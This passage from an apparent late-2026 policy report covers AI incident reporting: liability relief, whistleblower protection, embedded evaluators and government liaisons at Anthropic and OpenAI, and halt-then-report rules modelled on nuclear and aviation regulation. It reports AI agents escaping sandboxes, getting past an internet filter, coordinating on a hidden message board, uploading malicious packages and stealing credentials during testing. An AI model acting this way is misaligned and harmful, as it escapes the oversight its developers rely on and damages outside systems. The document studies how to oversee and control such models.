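The Trump administration moved from threats towards leniency in about a month. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates the Super Intelligence Force's warning against late reports to 10 October. A week later, its chairman, Jay Clayton, was asked in an interview about AI products that hack websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also called for candid dialogue between companies and the government, which is harder when every admission may establish responsibility.

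On 12 November the force met at the White House and reportedly urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Its officials thought that existing standards for regulatory action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to an unnamed official whom Bloomberg quoted, as relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

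Other accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes liability relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, describes relief for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. CNA reported that the task force discussed legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treated reporting standards for developers as a separate subject.

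Geller's version has the best support because he quotes the force's own statement, which refers to organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place". That phrase fits a bank or hospital under attack better than the developer of the attacking model. If this reading is right, the proposal would produce more reports from victims but do little to make developers more candid about dangers they see first.

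The proposal's value to a developer would also depend on details the force has not published. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine, so an agency that promised only to take no action for 12 months could wait for the promise to expire and then use what the company had told it. A company would need a written assurance that covers its report permanently, and even that might not bind courts or state governments.

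No agency appears to have announced such a limit by early December. The Justice Department announced the Johnson Controls settlement the day after the meeting. *Defense Contractor Deal Shows Cyber Attestations' FCA Risk* (Artiga-Purcell, 2026) describes another settlement, in which two defence contractors agreed to pay $13 million although the government's announcement mentioned no breach. Both cases concern security promises in federal contracts, so they do not contradict the proposal, but they give a cautious lawyer little reason to expect leniency.

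Developers also have to consider the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic included FTC scrutiny among the risks in its IPO filing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force and attended the November meeting, so a developer that reports an incident to the force is also informing the head of an agency that may sue it.

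California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and a federal recommendation does not bind him. Such investigations may encourage reporting, because a company that expects investigators to examine its records has less to gain from hiding an incident. But they discourage reporting if the company believes an early report will only give investigators evidence. The FTC and California could reduce this deterrent by publishing how much credit they give for prompt disclosure.

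### Protection for employees

Each employee who knows about a hidden incident raises the company's risk of discovery. If ten people know and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because they share managers and a fear of losing their jobs. Laws against retaliation aim to reduce that fear.

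SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable provision.

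California's protection is too narrow for events like those of May and June. An infrastructure engineer who noticed the agents' message board might not have been responsible for critical safety incidents. Even a safety specialist would have needed to connect the board with a possible catastrophe on the law's scale to be protected. Other employment laws may protect people who report illegal conduct, but the board was not obviously illegal. Protecting anyone who reports a suspected control incident in good faith would remove the limits on both who is protected and what they can report.

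Financial rewards can persuade people to report when job protection does not. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Two such suits led to the Johnson Controls settlement, which Steptoe counted as the second cybersecurity settlement that month to begin with a whistleblower. The act covers developers only through their government contracts. Large rewards may also tempt an employee to build a case instead of raising the alarm inside the company, so rewards in emergencies should be available only to people who report promptly.

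### The case against a safe harbour

Critics object that a safe harbour excuses negligence. If a developer can avoid a penalty by reporting an incident, it may spend less on secure test environments. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the head of the American privacy organisation EPIC, calls it dangerous to limit technology companies' liability while AI systems are finding software flaws at an alarming rate. The article opposes a Senate telecommunications bill, but its argument also applies to the November proposal. Kaplow and Shavell's theory supports the objection in part, since complete forgiveness removes some of the incentive to take care.

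Legislators can answer much of this objection by attaching conditions to the protection. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would have protected AI developers from many lawsuits if they published how their systems work, but not if they acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits under new GOP bill*. The EPA's policy on voluntary disclosure lets the agency recover whatever a company gained by breaking the rules, even when it waives the rest of the fine. A safe harbour for AI incidents could likewise cover only prompt, complete reports of conduct that was not reckless, and leave victims free to claim compensation.

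Those conditions would have excluded some reports in 2026. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already documented, so that report was not prompt. The Hugging Face attack would have been harder to judge. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after responders found that somebody had administrator-level control of a shared system. A regulator might call that reckless, but OpenAI could reply that it had rebuilt the system and that senior staff did not know about the message board.

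If a company cannot predict how officials will judge its conduct, the promise of leniency has less influence on what it writes in the first hours. The law could avoid this by protecting the report without excusing the conduct. Officials could never use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company that sent it, even if the company had been reckless. They would decide later, from other evidence, whether to reduce the fine. Guilty companies would sometimes escape punishment because they hold most of that evidence, but officials would have the warning while they could still act on it.

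## Government staff and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Government staff and outside evaluators who already work inside an AI company can see evidence of an incident without waiting for the company to report it. Legal protection for incident reports has no effect until the company decides to write one.

An embedded liaison is a government employee stationed inside a developer with continuing access to its people and records. An embedded evaluator has similar access but works for an independent organisation. In an emergency, a liaison can call the government directly, while an evaluator's contract may require them to call the company first. By early December 2026, evaluators were working at Anthropic and beginning pilots at OpenAI, but no government appeared to have stationed an employee at either company.

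### How much time an insider could save

The Medicare breach is the clearest example of how a liaison could help. A liaison who sat in on OpenAI's security reviews in August could have reported the breach about four weeks before the company did.

It is less certain that a liaison would have helped in the Hugging Face case. A liaison could have questioned OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. An outsider has no product deadline and so may judge more calmly, but also knows less about what normal activity looks like.

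An embedded team also cannot read every transcript. Suppose ten of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched contained a serious incident, and outsiders read 1,300 at random, about as many transcripts as METR and Redwood covered at OpenAI. They would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they read 14,100, the chance would rise to 65%. A small team therefore needs the developer's automatic alerts and search tools, and it should spend some of its time testing whether those tools miss incidents.

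Access alone does not shorten the delay. A liaison who sees every alert but must consult the company's lawyers before calling anyone saves little time. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss has a reason to soften criticism of it.

### Anthropic and METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes embedded evaluators as his first step. Each company would give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) during and after training. The commitment does not specify who would receive the incident reports. Anthropic adopted the commitment without waiting for its rivals,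 and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work at the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether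 it agreed with the removal. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

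Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the programme aims to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. METR's terms close much of this gap, but they do less to close the one between the company and the government, because a published assessment usually takes weeks or months. METR does not appear to have a special right to call a government during an emergency, or any power to stop a model.

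Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms partly answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR on site.

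Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because bank examiners work in teams and follow procedures established over decades. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

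### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI took two months to announce its own programme. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered them credible partners but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

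METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical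 difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

The restrictions on conversations could matter most in an emergency. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under such terms, an assessor in late May might have learned nothing about the agents' message board unless the approved list included the team that noticed it.

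Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This warning is useful to readers, but they receive it only with the final report.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment apart from computing and workspace, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the category of model behind the Hugging Face attack. It can bypass OpenAI's managers and take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its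 complete findings. This is the closest that either company's programme comes to giving outsiders direct contact with somebody who could stop a model, though the committee is still part of OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees have reason to be careful about what they tell the assessors. In the autumn the company fired three people who had worked on safety, and a spokesperson said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, an embedded evaluator whom employees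 avoid learns mostly what managers choose to present.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with embedded evaluators. By agreement with OpenAI, Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details are unsettled.

### What Washington has asked for

The federal government has endorsed outside evaluators without sending any of its own staff. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor that also checks them, and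 an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. None of these layers includes or reports to a government, so an auditor could find a serious danger and report it to the board as agreed without any official learning of it.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested a similar arrangement in October, MeriTalk reported. Under his proposal, auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He promised that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, but the arrangement would still leave officials without an early warning.

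Federal testing before release gives officials a more direct view, because government specialists can experiment with a model themselves. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for testing frontier models this way, and five developers have agreed to take part. The specialists do not see how a developer used its model in the preceding months, when the most serious incident of 2026 occurred. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and that many dangers depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model.

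### California's licensed auditors

California's November recommendations would require outside verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the state's governor. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. It would also consider having officials, rather than developers, choose the auditors.

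Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had explained the need for this at a state Senate hearing in October. CalMatters quotes him as testifying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will be invited back. Even without a threat, an evaluator who expects to negotiate next year's access may decide that a doubtful finding is not worth an argument, and no document will record the decision.

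California law already provides part of the system for outside evaluation of AI companies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a commission would set minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, and write procedures for suspending auditors.

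Compulsory audits would still leave the state dependent on what auditors can see and are allowed to report. To inform halt decisions, the legislation should give auditors full access to internal models, alerts and staff messages, and give the state their reports without the company's redactions. It should also let auditors contact the state immediately, because a regulator who receives a complete audit every quarter may still learn of an emergency three months late.

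### Four kinds of resident inspector

American regulators have stationed people inside dangerous or fragile industries for more than a century. The table compares four arrangements, one of which relied on the company's own employees.

| Inspectors | Employer | Who pays | Power to stop work on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Mostly the industry, through compulsory fees | None, but the NRC can order a shutdown |
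| Examiners in large banks | Federal bank regulators | Compulsory fees or central bank income | None, but the regulators can issue orders |
| Meat inspectors | Department of Agriculture | Taxpayers, with plants paying for overtime | Yes |
| Authorised representatives at Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | They could refuse to approve a design |

Industries pay for much of their own supervision without choosing their supervisors. A nuclear operator, for example, cannot stop paying the NRC's fees after an unwelcome finding. AI evaluators that refuse payment from developers avoid one source of pressure, but donors may not be able to fund enough of them to cover every frontier developer. A compulsory levy on developers, distributed by the state, would provide enough funding without letting developers withhold it from evaluators.

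The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and extended the programme to every operating plant after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Federal rules require plants to give inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Most sites have two inspectors, who normally stay no longer than seven years and report to an NRC regional office. Inspectors cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but they can call their superiors at the NRC, which has that power.

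No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since then, though better training and equipment also helped. The programme came close to failing at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors at the plant had known about acid deposits but hadn't realised what they meant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner financial losses.

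Bank examiners have offices inside the largest American banks and can see almost any record. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that people inside the Fed were afraid to speak up. Regulators can come to serve the firms they regulate, which is called capture, and one person Beim interviewed had seen this set in within three weeks.

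Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. Segarra said the Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling who was right. The recordings show supervisors hesitating to press the bank even when they disliked what it was doing, which supports Beim's more general point.

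A large staff can also miss serious problems. A Senate investigation found that another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase but failed to notice the risky trades that cost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012.

**Slaughterhouses.** Meat inspectors have the strongest powers of the four. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906, federal inspectors examine animals before and after slaughter, and no meat can be sold without their mark. An inspector can slow or stop the production line immediately, without asking permission. The plant can appeal to the inspector's superiors.

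Visual inspection of meat works well for finding diseased carcasses. It worked badly in 1993, when hamburgers contaminated with E. coli killed four children, because nobody can see bacteria by looking at meat. The government responded with rules that required plants to identify hazards and test for microbes. In 2024, a listeria outbreak linked to a Boar's Head factory in Virginia killed ten people. Inspectors knew the plant was dirty, because they had recorded 69 violations there in the preceding year. They had the power to stop production, but it continued.

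**Boeing.** The Federal Aviation Administration has relied on manufacturers' employees to check aircraft designs since the 1950s, because it could never hire enough engineers. From 2009, Boeing managed these employees through its own unit, which grew to about 1,500 people. A few dozen FAA staff supervised the unit.

During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing strengthened a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor, and did not fully inform the FAA. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who may serve as a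 representative and protected representatives' direct communication with the agency.

### Why some inspectors deferred

The four case histories suggest that the inspector's employer matters a great deal, though they cannot show how much any single safeguard contributed. Boeing's representatives had the technical knowledge and the legal duty, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. OpenAI's approved contacts are in a similar position when they speak to Apollo. An embedded evaluator is somewhere between a Boeing representative and an NRC inspector, because the evaluator works for an outside organization, but that organization still needs the company's permission to return.

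By Segarra's account, working for the New York Fed rather than the bank she examined did not protect her from pressure to soften a finding, because the pressure came from her own managers. NRC staff faced the same problem over Davis-Besse, at a higher level of the agency. An AI liaison would need a way around a reluctant supervisor, such as the right to record a dissent that goes automatically to the agency's head and its inspector general.

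Rotation makes friendships less likely to affect findings, but every new inspector has to learn the site from scratch. The NRC first limited assignments to five years, then extended the limit to seven. AI companies change their systems so quickly that a liaison who left after one year might only just have become useful. Overlapping terms of two or three years would keep some experienced liaisons on site. Restrictions on later jobs also help. After the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, Congress in 2004 barred senior examiners from taking such jobs for a year. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

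Technical skill determines what an inspector can recognise. At Davis-Besse and in the hamburger outbreak, inspectors were in the right place but did not see the danger. AI evaluators probably have more of this skill than most government officials. Their weakness comes after they recognise a danger, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings do not influence decisions.

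A meat inspector can stop the line, but giving a liaison the same power over a frontier model would be riskier. Stopping a model costs far more than stopping a line for an hour, and a single liaison may misread strange but harmless behaviour. A narrower power might work, in which the liaison could suspend one training run or test for a few hours while the agency's duty officer and the company's engineers discussed it. On 27 June, for example, such a pause would have affected only a hacking test and cost OpenAI very little.

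A team of outside evaluators could do the technical analysis, while one or two government liaisons received the same alerts and could phone an official with the authority to order a halt. If the evaluators could also call the liaisons without the company's consent, the government would not need to hire its own evaluation team like METR's.

### Secrecy and leaks

Developers can fairly object that every additional person with access adds a risk of theft or leaks. Model weights are worth billions of dollars, and a government liaison would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry one company's methods to the other, even unintentionally.

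But someone who reads alerts and incident records rarely needs to copy a model's weights or know the details of its architecture. METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, and OpenAI will provide devices for Transluce's staff, which makes it easier to control and record what the evaluators open. Bank examiners handle secrets that could move markets, and they can go to prison for improperly disclosing them. A similar penalty for AI liaisons would be reasonable, as long as it never applied to an emergency report to the proper authority.

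Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information from the government. A company may have a good reason to leave a detail out of a public report, but that reason does not justify keeping it from an official who must decide whether to order a halt.

### Scarce expertise

Developers can outbid governments for the few people who know how to interpret an AI agent's transcripts. The later career moves of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* happen to illustrate this. One member of its writing group has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Ziosi and co-authors conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A state that licenses auditors before enough good ones exist will have to choose between weak audits and long delays.

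The testing methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the setting of the test. This is a serious problem for anyone who certifies a model as safe, but it matters less for a liaison, who mostly needs to establish what a model has done and whether it is still doing it. Governments should fill the liaison posts first, perhaps with experienced security investigators instead of AI researchers. Two liaisons at each of six developers would require only twelve people, or roughly forty if they had to cover nights and weekends.

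### Government misuse of access

A government could use a liaison to search customers' conversations, gather material for unrelated prosecutions or put pressure on a company whose politics it disliked. The June directive against Anthropic gave developers a reason to take these risks seriously. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters. A company being sued by the state would hesitate to let a state employee read its engineers' messages, and the engineers might start to discuss problems by telephone instead of in writing.

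The law can limit what government liaisons inside AI companies see and how the government uses it. It can restrict liaisons to evidence about dangerous model behaviour, require a warrant to read customers' conversations, and require a record of every search that the company and a court can inspect. It can also separate the officials who order a halt from those who impose fines or bring lawsuits, and give only the first group automatic access to what liaisons see. Prosecutors could still obtain the same records through ordinary legal procedures.

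An independent evaluator offers stronger protection against a hostile administration, because the government would receive information only when a legal trigger required the evaluator to send it. This arrangement would add some delay, and the government would depend on the evaluator's judgement about whether the trigger applies. Countries with weak courts or politicised agencies may sensibly prefer it, but they would need to guarantee the evaluator a place inside the company and require it to alert the government when it finds an imminent danger.

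## Halting first and reporting afterwards

The engineers who run a model can usually stop it faster than a government can, even one with a liaison inside the company. A law can let those engineers halt the model before they consult an official, then require them to report soon afterwards. The government gives up the chance to prevent a needless halt, but it no longer has to understand a danger before anyone acts on it.

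### Permission, duty and prior approval

Legislators can let a developer halt its model without asking first, require it to halt when a defined trigger occurs, or forbid it from halting until an official approves.

Developers are already allowed to switch off their own models, since no frontier AI law in the United States forbids it. Writing that permission into law would matter only where another obligation conflicts with it, such as a contract promising a hospital uninterrupted service. A duty to halt would change more, because it would cover cases where the company prefers to continue, such as the risks between 1% and 8% in the earlier invented example.

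A sudden halt mostly harms people who have built a model into work that cannot wait. If a hospital uses one to summarise patients' records at night, there may be too few doctors on duty to read the records in time. A utility that lets AI agents schedule urgent repairs may no longer employ the people who used to do it. Other companies build models into their products, so some of the people affected won't know that they depend on one.

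Such customers might want the law to require prior approval. An official could check that the hospital had a fallback and stop a developer from using safety as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service. American telephone companies already need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before they discontinue a service, though the commission can authorise an emergency discontinuance.

If a model is dangerous, however, requiring prior approval would leave the decision to the government, which knows less about the danger than the developer does, when delay could do the most harm. The systems customers depend on most may also be the most dangerous to leave running, because an agent that misbehaves inside a hospital's network can hurt patients.

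To protect these customers without delaying a halt, legislators could require developers to keep an older version of the model ready as a fallback, telephone critical customers when a halt begins, and stop only the dangerous function when that is enough. A hospital, for example, might lose a model's ability to operate other software but still use it to summarise text. Official approval makes more sense before a restart than before a halt, because there is usually time to wait for it.

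### Reactors, aircraft and clinical trials

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and drug trials have long let the people on the spot act first and report afterwards. The table lists the rules for four situations.

| Situation | Who decides | Standard of judgement | Deadline for reporting | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US reactor operator departs from the plant's licence | A licensed senior operator | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate lawful alternative apparent | One hour | Updates by telephone, then a written report |
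| A running US reactor shuts down unexpectedly | The operators or the automatic protection system | The plant's safety limits | Four hours | The same |
| A US pilot departs from flight rules | The pilot in command | An emergency that requires immediate action | None | A written report if the regulator asks for one |
| An EU drug trial faces an unexpected danger | The sponsor and the investigator | An event likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk | Seven days | National authorities, which must approve a restart after a safety halt |

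A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run. In 1982 the NRC proposed letting operators depart from these limits in an emergency, and the Code of Federal Regulations now allows it. A senior operator licensed by the NRC must approve the departure beforehand. The plant does not need the NRC's approval, but it must notify the agency within an hour. The NRC's later notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarified the approval requirement, which suggests that some plants had been unsure about it.

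A plant has longer to report an ordinary emergency shutdown. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown its specifications require, or that its protection system has unexpectedly stopped a running reactor. The shorter deadline for reporting a broken rule makes sense because engineers design reactors to stop safely, whereas an operator who departs from the licence is doing something that nobody has approved in advance.

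After a short first call, the plant's operator must immediately report any worsening of conditions, whether its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. It must also keep a telephone line open if the NRC asks. Within an hour of declaring an emergency at the alert level or above, it must switch on a data link that sends plant readings to the NRC. A separate rule requires a written report within 60 days. The NRC wants immediate reports because it may have to act to protect the public or answer public concern with accurate information.

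The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot the final authority on the aircraft's operation and allows departures from flight rules "to the extent required" by an emergency. The pilot sends a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration requests one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots nearly the same rule. This weak reporting duty does little harm in aviation, because air traffic controllers can often see an aircraft leave its course, and a pilot on board shares the passengers' danger. No controller watches a developer's test runs, so under a similar rule for AI, officials would not know when to request a report.

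The EU's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires a clinical trial's sponsor and investigator to take urgent safety measures when an unexpected event seriously threatens the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must notify the countries concerned without undue delay, and at most seven days after taking the measures.

The regulation's chapter *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial* gives a sponsor who halts the whole trial for safety reasons up to 15 days to send a notice with the reasons and the planned follow-up. The sponsor then needs authorisation to restart. After a halt for another reason, such as a shortage of supplies, the sponsor only has to announce the restart within 15 days of it. *Temporary halt*, guidance from CCMO, the Dutch authority that oversees medical research, explains the same distinction to sponsors.

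Stopping a trial is therefore easier than resuming it, which protects patients. But a sponsor that fears slow authorisation has a reason to hesitate before stopping, or to describe a safety halt as something else. The temptation would be stronger for an AI developer, whose rivals may release a new model while it waits.

All of these regulators also know a good deal about the plant or trial before they hear that it has been halted. The NRC has licensed the plant, and the national authorities have approved the trial's protocol. An NRC duty officer who hears that a reactor has tripped knows roughly what to ask next, but a California official who received a similar call about an unreleased model might never have heard of the model.

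### The halts of July to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 without a government order. The table shows how much each halt covered and when outsiders first heard of the halt or its cause.

| Halt | What stopped | What kept running | First known notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19–29 July | The hacking tests, then all work with the main model's family | Other models, and some work with the main model until 25 July | Public, 21 July; detailed dates on 26 August |
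| Anthropic, from 23 July | All cybersecurity evaluations | Training, other kinds of test and public models | Irregular and the affected organisations, 27 July; public, 30 July |
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Other training | Public, 18 August |
| Anthropic, several weeks before 31 August | Higher-risk training of unreleased models | Lower-risk training and public models | Public, 31 August |
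| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running the most capable models with tools | Work without tools, and less capable models | Public, by 25 September |

Anthropic's halt of 23 July came closest to what a halt-first rule would require. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old transcripts and stopped all cyber evaluations that same day, when it knew only that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified all three breaches on 24 July. Three days later it notified Irregular, its testing partner, and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two.

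Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the first breach had happened in April, and a halt in July could not undo the harm. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it ran on 15 real systems before the registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. Mythos 5 also stole a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.

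Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, revealed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Anthropic had disclosed a pause in its evaluations a month earlier, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the two pauses together. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, as had the internal and external evaluations. A government that relied on the announcement would have learned of the training pause too late to ask whether it was broad enough.

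Anthropic's July halt covered only tests of hacking skills, so other tests continued, including the one that produced the visa applications in August. At the end of August, selected partners also still had access to Mythos 5, which runs without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public models.

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks (Nolan, 2026), and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The September pause followed an agent's escape on the 20th. The agent got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, but it did not make clear whether the wider pause covered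 use by paying customers. The company would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Its pilot with METR, announced in mid-November, suggests that large-scale training had resumed or was about to.

There is no public evidence that either company notified a government when it began any of these halts. Anthropic doesn't mention doing so in either of its posts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, knew about one of the incidents behind Anthropic's pause, but only because it had run the test itself. If the NRC's four-hour deadline had applied, a regulator would have heard from OpenAI on 19 or 20 July and from Anthropic by the early hours of 24 July. The public heard from Anthropic nearly a week after that.

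### How a halt can go wrong

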